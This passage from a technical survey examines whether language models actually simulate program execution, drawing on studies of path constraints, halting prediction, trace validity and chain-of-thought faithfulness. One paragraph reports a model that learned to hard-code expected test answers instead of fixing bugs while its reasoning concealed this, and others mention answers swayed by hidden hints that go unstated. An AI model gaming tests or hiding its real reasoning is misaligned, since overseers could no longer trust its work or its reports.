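A model can read "bad!" in the code, as a fuzzer with a dictionary does, or solve x + 3 = 13 with algebra, both without following a run. Good scores on path problems are therefore evidence of a different skill from simulation, and a model that scores badly on them may still be able to follow a single run correctly.

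## How models do on path problems

### Finding an input that follows a given path

A symbolic execution tool turns a path into constraints and passes them to a solver. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do both jobs. They gave 14 models the record of a path and asked for an input that follows it. The programs were 210 solutions to LeetCode problems, all with many branches. The researchers got the paths by running each solution on the two or three example inputs that LeetCode publishes with the problem. They dropped paths of more than 1,000 statements. The remaining 509 paths averaged 233 statements and 103 branches.

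The models did not see the whole program, only the lines that ran, in order, with labels for loops and branches. For the toy program on [3, 1, 2], the prompt would contain roughly this:

```
line 2: total = 0
line 3: for x in numbers    (iteration 1)
line 4: if x > 1            (true)
line 5: total += x
line 3: for x in numbers    (iteration 2)
line 4: if x > 1            (false)
line 3: for x in numbers    (iteration 3)
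line 4: if x > 1            (true)
line 5: total += x
line 3: for x in numbers    (no numbers left)
line 6: return total
```

Any list of three numbers works if the first and third are greater than 1 and the second is not. The researchers ran the program on each model's answer and counted it as correct only if the new path matched the given one from start to finish. They then repeated the test without the loop counters, and again without the true and false labels as well. These are the percentages of correct answers for nine of the models, of which the first five are reasoning models:

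| Model | All labels | No loop counters | No counters or branch labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65.6 | 50.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-thinking 235B | 65.0 | 53.6 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.4 | 53.8 | 13.9 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 54.4 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| o3-mini | 52.1 | 36.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.8 | 37.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 45.6 | 45.8 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 32.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.4 | 10.6 | 5.9 |

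On paths with fewer than 10 branches, the best conventional models did about as well as the reasoning models. Between 10 and 50 branches, the best reasoning models stayed above 60%, while the conventional ones fell below 40% once a path had more than 30. Beyond 50 branches, accuracy was below 40% at most lengths, and the strongest models had no clear lead. (Many of the paths must therefore be much shorter than the average of 103 branches, or o4-mini could not have reached 65.6% overall.)

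Wang and colleagues also read the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1. In one successful case, they describe five stages:

1. The model summarizes the path.
2. It works out what it can settle early, such as the length of the input list, which it gets by counting iterations.
3. It goes along the path step by step and collects the constraints.
4. It solves them, sometimes by trying out values.
5. It runs through the program on its proposed input and starts again if the path comes out wrong.

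This is close to what a concolic tool does. The third stage resembles symbolic execution, and the fifth is an ordinary simulation of one run. If the text reflects how the model found its answer, the model used simulation as part of a search, mainly to check its guesses.

For 50 of DeepSeek-R1's 180 failures, two of the researchers looked for the first mistake in the reasoning. In 27 cases the model had misunderstood a piece of Python:

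- 13 involved library functions, often for data structures such as queues and heaps.
- 7 involved loops.
- 6 involved conditions or loops written inside a single line.
- 1 involved an operator.

Another 13 were reasoning errors, about half of them involving recursion, function calls or classes. In five cases the model later misstated which way a branch had gone, and in four it made an unfounded assumption or gave a final answer that didn't fit its own reasoning. Only one failure began with an arithmetic error. The model seems to follow the code, and its failures look more like misinterpretations of what some parts do than random slips over a long run.

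### Could the models have remembered the inputs?

The example inputs appear on LeetCode's website with the problems, and the prompt included the name of the function. A model could therefore recognize the problem and recall an input from training, without reasoning about the path.

The sharp drop in performance without labels seems to count against the idea that models only recall examples. Removing the labels leaves the function's name and all its executed lines in place, so recall alone should have worked just as well. The 509 paths came from 210 problems, so a model that knew one example for each problem and always gave that one would have matched about 41% of the paths. Without labels, the best model reached 20%.

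The collapse rules out recall as the whole explanation of 65.6%, but recall combined with some checking could still explain a large part of it. Suppose o4-mini remembered all the examples for about half of the problems. Without labels, it might have to pick one of them at random, which would give it roughly the 20% it got. With labels, it could count the iterations to pick the right example, and so get up to half of all the paths right.

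Comparing problems from before and after a model's training data ended gives better evidence. For o3-mini, that date was October 2023. It solved 52.8% of the paths from older problems and 46.9% of those from newer ones, whose examples it is very unlikely to have seen. Most of the reasoning models with later training data also did worse on the newer problems, probably because those paths were longer (289 statements on average, compared with 220). Judging from the percentages, only about 60 paths came from the newer problems, so the comparison is rough. Still, o3-mini must have solved nearly half of those paths without recalling their examples.

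The large drop in scores from removing the labels is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that models lose information they need to keep track of the path. Yet most of that information should still be there. In the toy example, the condition on line 4 is true whenever line 5 comes next and false whenever line 3 does. The researchers' software used almost the same rule to create the labels, checking whether the next executed line was the one directly after the condition. Without labels, a model has to make this inference at every branch, and at 99% accuracy per branch it would get through 103 branches without a mistake only 36% of the time. Models may also have misread the unlabeled list as ordinary code. In either case, the low scores don't show that the models couldn't handle the constraints.

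### Recognizing a path that no run can follow

All the paths in the first task came from real runs, so a suitable input always existed. In a second task, Wang and colleagues asked models to judge paths that might be infeasible. They took 120 programs that can divide by zero and used software to list possible paths through each one, without checking whether any input would follow them. They then added some paths by hand and labeled all 2,010 themselves:

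| Type of path | Number |
|---|---|
| Some input follows it to the end without dividing by zero | 307 |
| No input can follow it | 258 |
| Some input follows it until the program divides by zero | 1,445 |

Always answering "division by zero" would be right 71.9% of the time. Only one of the 14 models, Qwen3 235B, did better, with 82.9%, but it recognized only 6.6% of the infeasible paths. DeepSeek-R1 recognized 96.5% of them but got 36.2% of the whole set right, because it also called most of the crashing paths infeasible.

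In one case, DeepSeek-R1 found the division by zero and explained it correctly. It then kept going, noticed that a branch condition did not fit, and changed its answer to "invalid". Wang and colleagues call this overthinking, and DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate when it wrote more, even on paths of similar length. The disagreement may be partly about what the labels mean. If a program crashes partway along a listed path, no run can follow the rest of it, so "infeasible" is a reasonable description. But the prompt told models to use the division-by-zero label in such cases, so the answer was wrong by the rules of the test.

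This can't be the main problem, because models did little better with the crashing paths left out. Six models scored between 51.5% and 60.7% when asked only whether a path was feasible. Always answering "feasible" would have scored 54.3%. DeepSeek-R1 said that 72% of the feasible paths were infeasible. So models that can often find an input for a long path are close to guessing when they have to decide whether any input exists.

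### Copying a symbolic execution tool, or replacing its solver

A more ambitious task is to predict everything a symbolic execution tool would produce. Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, ran KLEE on 100 C programs averaging about 16 lines. For each path it explores, KLEE writes a test input and files that list the constraints. The researchers trained GPT-4o on the results for 80 of the programs and asked it to produce the files for the other 20.

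GPT-4o got the number of paths right for four programs. For one 15-line program, KLEE found 1,002 paths and the model predicted 12. For another, KLEE found 3 and the model predicted 27. The model also had to reproduce the path with the most constraints, and did so for four of 20 programs. Two of those four have identical statistics and may be versions of the same code.

This is weak evidence about path reasoning in general. Eighty examples are very few, GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and the training examples went straight from the program to KLEE's files without showing any intermediate steps. The files for 1,002 paths would probably also exceed GPT-4o's output limit. The experiment mostly confirms that a model can't list a large set of paths by recognizing what KLEE's output usually looks like.

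Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, divide the work differently. In their tool AutoBug (an earlier version was called AutoExe), ordinary software splits the program into paths, and a language model does only the job of the solver. AutoBug also leaves the constraints as code instead of translating them into formulas. Suppose a program sets z to x + 2 if x > y and to x × y otherwise, and a programmer wants to know whether z always ends up greater than y. For the second branch, the model receives something like this:

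```
assume x <= y
z = x * y
```

GPT-4 correctly answered that z is not always greater than y, and gave x = 1 as a counterexample. AutoBug's approach lets the model handle things that are difficult for solvers, such as library calls and linked data structures. It also limits the number of questions by grouping all paths that cover the same lines, so a loop that could repeat forever adds only a few groups. AutoBug then removes any lines that don't affect the property in question.

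Across seven open models, this raised average accuracy from 86.4% to 91.1% on 85 Python programs, compared with showing the model the whole program. On 31 harder programs in Python and C, it rose from 65.9% to 72.4%. Small models generally gained the most, although Gemma 3 27B did worse with AutoBug on both sets. The researchers also tried five known bugs in real Linux-style desktop programs, using two small models. Both found three of the bugs when they saw only the relevant lines, one when they saw whole functions, and none when they saw whole files. (Every program in this test had a bug, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.)

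An example from Li and colleagues suggests why whole programs cause trouble. They asked whether a function called `closest_integer`, which rounds a number, could ever return a result larger in absolute value than the original. It can, since 2.5 becomes 3. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly when it was given the whole function, but correctly when it was given only the lines for numbers ending in .5. Li and colleagues suspect that the model at first relied on what such a function is supposed to do instead of what this one does, which is the kind of mistake that the pattern-matching account predicts. Splitting up the program did not entirely solve the problem. For numbers that do not end in .5, the model answered that the result is never larger, and the researchers wrongly agreed, although 1.7 rounds to 2.

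Stronger models seem to need less of this help. *NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes tests for Java programs. It uses a solver for purely numerical paths and a language model for the 81% of paths that involve objects, text or library calls. The tests it wrote with Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 88.9% of branches. Without the step in which the model works out inputs for those paths, coverage was still 88.2%, because the model found suitable inputs while writing the tests. An earlier system, which tells the model which paths are still uncovered but doesn't solve them first, reached 87.2% with the same model.

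### Deciding whether a program ever stops

Some questions about paths are out of reach even for a perfect simulator. Take this loop, where `i` can start as any whole number:

```
while i != 0:
    i = i - 2
```

Starting from 6, the program stops after three passes. Starting from 3, `i` becomes 1, then -1, then -3, and so on. Simulating more passes can't rule out that the program will stop on the next one. We can tell it never stops because an odd number minus 2 is still odd, so `i` can never reach 0. A simulation can show that a program runs forever if the program returns to exactly the same state, but that never happens here. A single run also can't show that a program stops on every input.

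Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave models 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for software that proves facts about programs. About two thirds of them stop on every input. For the others, a model also has to supply a *witness*, which is a graph of program states and the steps between them, containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. An automatic tool then checks the witness. The competition's scoring punishes wrong answers heavily:

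| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says the program always stops | 2 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly says it can run forever | -16 |
| Wrongly says it always stops | -32 |

To avoid the penalties, the researchers took ten answers from a model for each program and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. GPT-5 then scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the 2025 competition, behind a specialized tool called PROTON. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 546. These rankings don't account for differences in computing resources, since the competition gave each tool only 15 minutes of ordinary processor time per program.

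The models were much less successful at producing witnesses. When GPT-5 correctly classified a program as able to run forever, its witness was valid only 41.4% of the time. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 40.7%. Many of GPT-5's graphs failed the check because they did not describe a possible infinite run. Formatting errors were rarely the cause, and GPT-5 made none.

One explanation is that the models recognize types of loops that usually run forever without knowing why a particular one does. Sultan and colleagues argue that the models had not simply memorized the benchmark, because renaming functions and variables made no difference and scores fell as programs got longer. This is reasonable evidence against recall of specific programs, but a familiar type of loop would be just as recognizable with new names.

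The researchers therefore also tried a simpler kind of proof, in which the model states the exact condition under which the program runs forever. For the loop above, the right answer is "`i` is odd or negative". A solver checks that the model's condition matches the correct one for every possible input, so "`i` is odd" would count as wrong, and a lucky guess is unlikely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time on 40 short programs and 77% of the time on 40 others with products and squares.

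It also produced valid graphs for 80% of the first 40 programs, about twice its rate on the full benchmark, so the graph format alone can't explain the low overall rate. A likelier reason is that the full benchmark contains much longer programs, with a median of about 6,000 tokens. At least on short programs, the model can often identify exactly which inputs make a loop run forever, which it can't do just by following runs.

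### Input prediction and output prediction

If models predict outputs by executing programs, one might expect them to predict outputs far better than inputs, because finding an input also takes some searching. But Liu and colleagues found only a small gap in RE2-Bench. Across ten model settings and both levels of complexity, models correctly predicted 54.2% of outputs and 46.9% of inputs. This might suggest that the models weren't executing the programs.

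That would be a mistake, because the two tasks differ in how many answers count as correct. An output question usually has one right answer, while an input question may have many, and Liu and colleagues accepted any input that produced the right output. One program reads two numbers and prints 80 when they are 80 and 970. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-mini all answered "54 3", which also works. The first loop counts to 54 and the second adds another 26. (It is odd that all four models chose this pair, when 80 followed by any larger number would have been simpler. They may have seen it in training.)

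A model that predicts an input can also choose an easy case. To make the toy program return 5, it can answer [5] and trace only one number, whereas an output question might give it a list of thirty. A model that is good at execution can use that skill to check its guesses, as DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do, so better execution should improve both scores. The gap between the input and output scores depends on these factors as well as on how models predict outputs.

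The grading method can even reverse the order. When Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct field of an answer, models scored 69.3% on inputs and 57.0% on outputs. Inputs in real code are often objects with many fields, and a model can probably guess some of those fields without following the program.

Path-following has a similar weakness as a test of simulation. In the toy program, no branch depends on `total`, so a model could find an input for every path without ever computing `total`, even though the program returns it. A correct answer shows that the model handled the branch conditions, which it could not do just by recalling the program's usual output. Unless a later branch depends on a variable, a correct answer is not evidence that the model kept track of that variable. Even when a later branch does, the model may have used an expression such as `a + c` instead of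 following the actual values.

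## Whether the written steps are true and whether the answer depends on them

The steps a model writes before its answer, called a trace, may not match what the program does, in which case the trace is not valid. Whether or not the trace is valid, the model may have reached its answer some other way, in which case the trace is not causally faithful.

Suppose a model recognizes the toy program as "add up the larger numbers", gets 5 for [3, 1, 2] at once, and writes out the steps only because the prompt asked for them. It writes that the total goes from 0 to 3 to 5. Every step is true, but the model would have answered 5 whatever it had written. Suppose another model misreads `>` as `>=`, writes that the total goes from 3 to 4 to 6, and answers 6. Its answer depends entirely on the steps, which are false. False steps can also lead to the right answer, as when a model adds the 1 by mistake,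 then counts the 2 as a 1, and gets totals of 3, 4 and 5.

A researcher can check *trace validity* just by comparing the text with a record of the real run. *Causal faithfulness* is harder to check because it concerns what the model would have answered if the steps had been different. The researcher has to change the steps, or block the model's access to them, and see whether the answer changes.

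Much of the work on causal faithfulness builds on two papers from 2023, neither of them about code. Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always "A". The cues changed the models' answers, but the models gave plausible explanations that did not mention the cues. Lanham and colleagues instead changed the written reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed.

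It is often unclear what a correct chain of steps would be for an ordinary question. This is easier to determine for a program, because an interpreter can supply every true state.

### Questions about the middle of a run

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 programming problems. For each problem they collected about four programs, all written by language models, that do the same thing in different ways. A model passes a problem only if it predicts the right output for every program on every test input, which the researchers call *strict output consistency*. They also had language models write 243 questions about intermediate states, such as the value of a variable just after a loop stops, and got the answers by running the programs.

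The table gives the percentage of problems passed and the average percentage of state questions answered correctly. "Direct" means the prompt did not ask for steps.

| Model | Outputs, direct | States, direct | Outputs, chain of thought | States, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
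| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8 | 27.7 | 51.7 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0 | 62.9 | 34.1 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 18.9 |

With the direct prompt, GPT-5 passed 84.6% of the problems but answered only 19.0% of the state questions correctly, and it did not get all the state questions right for any problem. Gao and colleagues interpret this as "superficial execution", in which the model produces correct outputs through shortcuts without working out the states that lead to them. Asking for a chain of thought raised the score on state questions to 64.9%, which they take as a sign that explicit reasoning makes the process more accurate.

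This reading is doubtful because the model answers the two kinds of question in separate prompts, starting the program afresh each time. Its answer about a middle state therefore does not show what it did when it predicted the output. GPT-5 might have tracked the total correctly while predicting the output but failed to work out which moment the other question referred to. It might also have answered both questions correctly without using the middle state to get the output. The checkpoint questions about long runs have the same limitation.

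Still, a model that can reliably trace a run to its end should usually be able to report the state partway through, so a gap as large as GPT-5's needs explaining. Part of the explanation may be that the state questions are harder. Gao and colleagues told the models that wrote those questions to look for the most error-prone step in each run, but the outputs were not chosen in any comparable way.

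The other models' scores also fit poorly with the idea that state questions measure how well a model executes programs. With the direct prompt, Claude 3.7 answered 61.9% of them correctly, three times as many as GPT-5, but passed only 12.1% of the problems. If the state questions measured execution, Claude 3.7 would have to execute programs much better than GPT-5 but lose the result at the end. Strict output consistency exaggerates this contrast because one wrong output fails the whole problem. Under a more lenient score, Claude 3.7 averaged 67.2%. The wording of the prompt or the form of the answer may have caused some of the very low scores.

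With a chain of thought, seven of the eight models scored between 63.0% and 67.6% on the state questions, although they passed between 34.1% and 87.9% of the problems. Since such different models scored about the same, the questions themselves are probably part of what keeps the scores from going higher. Some may be ambiguous, for example about whether "the second iteration" counts from zero.

CoRE's comparison of equivalent programs avoids these problems because all the questions have the same form. Models typically did best on code written by models from the same company. OpenAI's models, for instance, scored 98.2% on code from other OpenAI models. Since equivalent programs return the same outputs, this suggests that a program's output is easier to predict when the code is written in a familiar way. But most models did second best on OpenAI's code, so that code may also be easier to follow.

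### Coherent steps with wrong values

A trace can contain wrong values and still follow the logic of a program. If a model writes that 1 > 1 is true and then adds the 1 to the total, it has made one mistake and then acted consistently with it. If it writes that 1 > 1 is false and then adds the 1 anyway, the steps contradict each other.

*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction in a task called CES. A model predicts the values of variables during a run, and the task checks whether the predictions are *coherent*, meaning they fit together as a possible execution even if some are wrong. This can expose a correct output that doesn't follow from the predicted run and may instead come from a shortcut or memorized data.

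Across 16 models, 81.42% of the predicted runs on HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python problems, were coherent. Of those, 46.92% ended in a correct output and 53.08% in an incorrect one. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all runs:

| Predicted run | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Coherent, correct output | 38% |
| Coherent, incorrect output | 43% |
| Incoherent | 19% |

The largest group looks like what a model would produce if it executed the program but made mistakes. A model that recognized a program and recalled its usual result should more often produce the opposite combination, a correct output after steps that don't lead to it. The CES paper reports that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest models tested, had the largest number of incoherent runs, mostly because they took shortcuts based on natural language. A model could take such a shortcut by inferring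 what a function is for from its descriptive name, before following any of the code.

CES also compares a model's results across tests that take the same path or different paths through a program. A model that can follow a path should succeed on other inputs that take it. The models' success across tests was mostly random (48.87%) or only weakly consistent (45.37%), which leaves less than 6% for strong consistency. This counts against reliable execution, but a model that executes programs with frequent slips would also succeed on some inputs and fail on others.

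### What goes wrong in the steps

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in models' reasoning. They used 427 Python programs, each with five regular inputs, five edge cases such as empty lists or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs. They asked DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to reason through every case. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

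The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the mistakes into nine categories. These are the totals for regular and edge-case inputs, added up across the four models:

| Category | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2 + 3 + 1 + (4 / 2) comes out as 9 | 670 |
| Indexing | The model loses its place in a long string | 127 |
| Misreported output | The steps give "aaayyyaba", but the answer is "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
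| Skipped statements | The model leaves out an update inside a loop | 113 |
| Missing checks | The model stops at 2639 when looking for a prime factor, though 2639 is not prime | 99 |
| Misread input | The model gets the length of the input wrong | 97 |
| Control flow | The model treats a false condition as true | 89 |
| Built-in functions | The model gives the wrong result for an MD5 hash | 55 |
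| Hallucination | The model makes up large numbers instead of calculating them | 34 |

Computation errors account for 48% of the 1,400 mistakes, while errors about which branch or iteration comes next account for 6%. When these models made a mistake, they were usually following the program but got a value wrong. The programs a model failed on also had fewer branches on average than the ones it succeeded on, so complicated control flow was not the main difficulty. The edge cases may explain some of this pattern, because huge numbers make even a simple program hard to calculate by hand.

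In the 116 misreported outputs, correct steps led to a wrong answer. In the example, the model had the right string but swapped two letters when it joined the characters. That looks like a copying slip rather than an answer from a separate source.

Abdollahi and colleagues examined only reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, so their counts don't measure how often a correct answer rests on invalid steps. That case is more worrying for anyone who reads the steps as evidence of execution. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska did check correct answers, and found that the share resting on invalid steps varied enormously between models.

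### Does the answer depend on the steps?

There is less evidence from code on whether the answer depends on the written steps than on whether the steps are true. The most direct test is to edit a written step and check whether the answer changes to match. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this on CRUXEval in *Breaking the Chain*. Qwen3-235B's answer agreed with its own trace 74% of the time, but with the edited trace only 17% of the time. They had turned off the model's reasoning mode. The original code was still in the prompt, so the model could answer from the code without using the trace.

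An experiment by Abdollahi and colleagues suggests that answers depend more on the written steps. They took 439 answers that were wrong because of a computation error, gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the right result for the failed calculation, and asked it to continue. Correcting that one step was enough to correct the answer in 59% of cases, leaving 181 wrong. A fresh attempt would have fixed some of these answers without the correction, but the researchers did not measure how many.

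The most controlled experiments train small networks from scratch on mazes and arithmetic puzzles, so that researchers can decide exactly what kind of steps the networks learn to write. These tasks resemble program execution because a definite procedure produces the steps and software can check them, but the networks never receive a program to run.

### Mazes and irrelevant traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example consisted of a maze, a written search and a correct path. The searches came from A*, a standard algorithm that gives each cell n a score:

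f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h estimates the distance from the cell to the goal. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest score, adds its neighbors to a list of cells to explore, and stops when it reaches the goal. The trace records each time the algorithm adds a cell to the list or finishes with one. A checker can replay the trace and find any illegal move, such as exploring a wall.

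The researchers then swapped the traces between mazes. In the swapped data, every maze still had its own correct path, but the search before it belonged to a different maze. These are the results on new mazes of the same type as in training:

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no traces |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

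The network trained on swapped traces wrote a search through an unrelated maze and then usually gave a correct path through the maze in its prompt. The path cannot have come from the content of that search. Yet a network trained to write only paths did far worse, so learning to write the irrelevant searches helped in some way. The extra text may give a network more forward passes in which to work on the maze internally, regardless of the text's content. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more for the traces to be consistent than meaningful. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then rose as the share of swapped traces grew.

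They also trained the networks further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces. One network had learned from correct traces on a more cave-like type of maze. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the original mazes, accuracy also rose, but validity stayed at about 98%. So rewarding only the answer sometimes makes the steps less true.

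Trace length was also an unreliable sign of how much work a problem took. On mazes like those in training, a network wrote longer traces when A* needed a longer search, but this relationship disappeared on an unfamiliar type of maze.

The maze result shows that a network can write a detailed, well-formed record of an algorithm's steps without using the record's content. It is uncertain how far this applies to programs. The maze examples all used the same algorithm, and one can find a path through a maze without A*. A program's output is often harder to find without following the program's steps.

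### Arithmetic with invalid steps

The second set of experiments is closer to code in this respect, because each value depends on earlier ones. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small networks on word problems from a generator called iGSM. One problem states how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many of certain organs each manatee has, then asks how many organs there are per marsh. The facts come in random order, and some are irrelevant. Apart from the names, the written solution looks much like a short program:

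```
w = 18
A = 3 + w
Q = A
m = Q + w
z = A * m
```

All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23, so the values are 18, 21, 21, 16 and 14. A checker verifies that each line uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last line answers the question.

The networks trained only on valid solutions with at most 15 operations. The table shows how one of them did at that limit and beyond it. The last column is an estimate from the published counts and assumes that every wrong answer came with an invalid trace.

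| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that still gave a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | about 29% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | about 27% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | about 30% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came after invalid steps. About half of those traces had correct arithmetic and defined every name, but used a quantity that the problem did not call for. A reader would have noticed the error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

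Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of valid steps as problems get longer. The figures support this, but the last column suggests that the connection between steps and answers did not weaken much. Longer problems had more invalid traces, and a little under a third of invalid traces led to a correct answer at every length.

Some of those correct answers involve no hidden reasoning. In the manatee problem, A and Q are both 21, so a network that writes m = A + w breaks the rules but still gets 16. Others will be luck, since always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The paper does not try to measure causal faithfulness, and its main result is compatible with networks that rely completely on their written steps.

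A further experiment suggests that the steps did matter. As in the maze study, the researchers trained networks on traces swapped in from unrelated problems, but this time those traces didn't help. On problems with 15 operations, a network with valid traces got 98.8% right, one with no traces got 24.7%, and one with swapped traces got 19.9%. Extra text alone was evidently not enough when every value depended on a long chain of earlier ones. Program execution usually has that structure too, so this result is probably more relevant to it than the maze result is.

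Larger models have shown a similar gap between steps and answers on tasks less like code. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained language models to answer questions about a text after naming the type of question and the relevant facts. Correct steps led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems. But answering from a passage also depends on reading and general knowledge, so true steps don't determine the answer as they would in a program.

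### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

Training experiments can't show what an existing model does with its steps. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a general measure for this. They distinguish two routes by which a prompt P can affect an answer A. It can act through the chain of thought C, which they write as P → C → A, or directly, as P → A. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that the answer depends on the prompt only through the chain of thought. This requires three things:

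- *Sufficiency.* The steps settle the answer. In the notation of information theory, H(A | C) is low, where H is the uncertainty that remains about A for someone who knows C. For the toy program, "total is 5" leaves no doubt, while "I will now run the loop" leaves plenty.
- *Completeness.* Once the steps are known, the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer. This is I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the additional information P gives about A. A hidden hint in the prompt that changes the answer without appearing in the steps would violate this.
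- *Necessity.* If the steps were different, the answer would be different. A correct trace that the model writes but doesn't use is sufficient without being necessary.

To estimate how much a model uses each route, Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. Writing gₜ for the sensitivity to token t, the share that belongs to the chain of thought is

Σ gₜ over the tokens in C / Σ gₜ over all tokens

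A high share suggests that the answer depends on the steps, and a high share for the prompt suggests a shortcut.

The sensitivity measure was tested on science questions with hints that changed the models' answers. In 89.4% of these cases, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that it had followed the hint, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The sensitivity measure also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, while a different measure, which blocks the model's access to its chain of thought, got the order wrong. With only two models, however, a random ranking would be right half the time.

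One of their experiments involved code, but the model had to repair programs rather than predict what they do. A small model was rewarded for passing a few visible tests, and it learned to write tables of the expected answers instead of fixing the bug. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its chain of thought almost never mentioned this. This is a clear failure of completeness, because the visible tests shaped the answer but the steps described something else.

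Applying the measure to output prediction would take care because the last line of a trace usually contains the output. The answer will then depend on that line even if the model worked out the output before writing anything. It would be more informative to measure whether each written state depends on the one before it.

The choice of problems can also distort a dependence score. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, point out that some researchers only include problems the model originally got right. Let C now stand for a correct original answer and A for an answer that changes appropriately after an edit, each counted as 1 or 0. Leaving out the wrong answers changes the score by

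Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model gets all the easy ones right and follows edits on 90% of them, while on the hard ones both figures are 50%. Over all problems it follows 70% of the edits. Among problems it got right, twice as many are easy as hard, so the figure rises to about 77%. The model hasn't become more faithful, but the sample has become easier.

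Pan and Pan tested GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems and found a difference of 7.4 percentage points. They recommend measuring dependence on all problems wherever possible. This is easy with programs, because an interpreter can calculate what should follow from any edit.

### Steps that are necessary but not true

A model may need its written steps to compute an answer even if they are not a true record of the computation, like the notes on Levy and colleagues' whiteboard. Invalid traces therefore don't prove that models don't work through programs or that their written steps are only for show.

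Puduppully and colleagues found evidence that this can happen. They shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training solution and left the rest intact. The networks learned to write a shuffled block followed by readable steps, so none of their traces passed the checker. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, a network still got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, three times the score of a network that wrote no steps. With 10% shuffled, it did as well as a network trained on perfect data. The shuffled text still contained all the names and values, and the networks had evidently learned to use them in that form.

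A model could treat a program in the same way. Suppose it ran the toy program on [3, 1, 2] by writing double the total at each step (6, 6 and 10), then halved the last number to get its answer. Every line would be wrong compared with a real run, but the model would still be tracking the program's state in the text, and it would have to start again if someone erased the last number.

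## What the network holds before it writes anything

When a model answers immediately, it leaves no written steps to check or edit. If it tracks a program's state, it must do so in its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. A network can work through only a limited amount of a program's execution this way, according to theoretical results, and experiments on small models give some idea of what it keeps.

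### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part brings information to a token from the tokens before it, and the feedforward part then transforms the information at each token separately. A layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a network with 32 layers can perform only a few dozen steps that depend on each other.

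Many computations that look sequential can be done in fewer sequential steps than they seem to need. Suppose a program repeatedly flips a true-or-false flag. An interpreter performs every flip, but the final value depends only on the starting value and whether the number of flips is even, and attention can count over any number of tokens in a single layer. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out how far such shortcuts reach for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input.

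| Task | Layers that are enough for T updates |
|---|---|
| Flip a flag | 1 |
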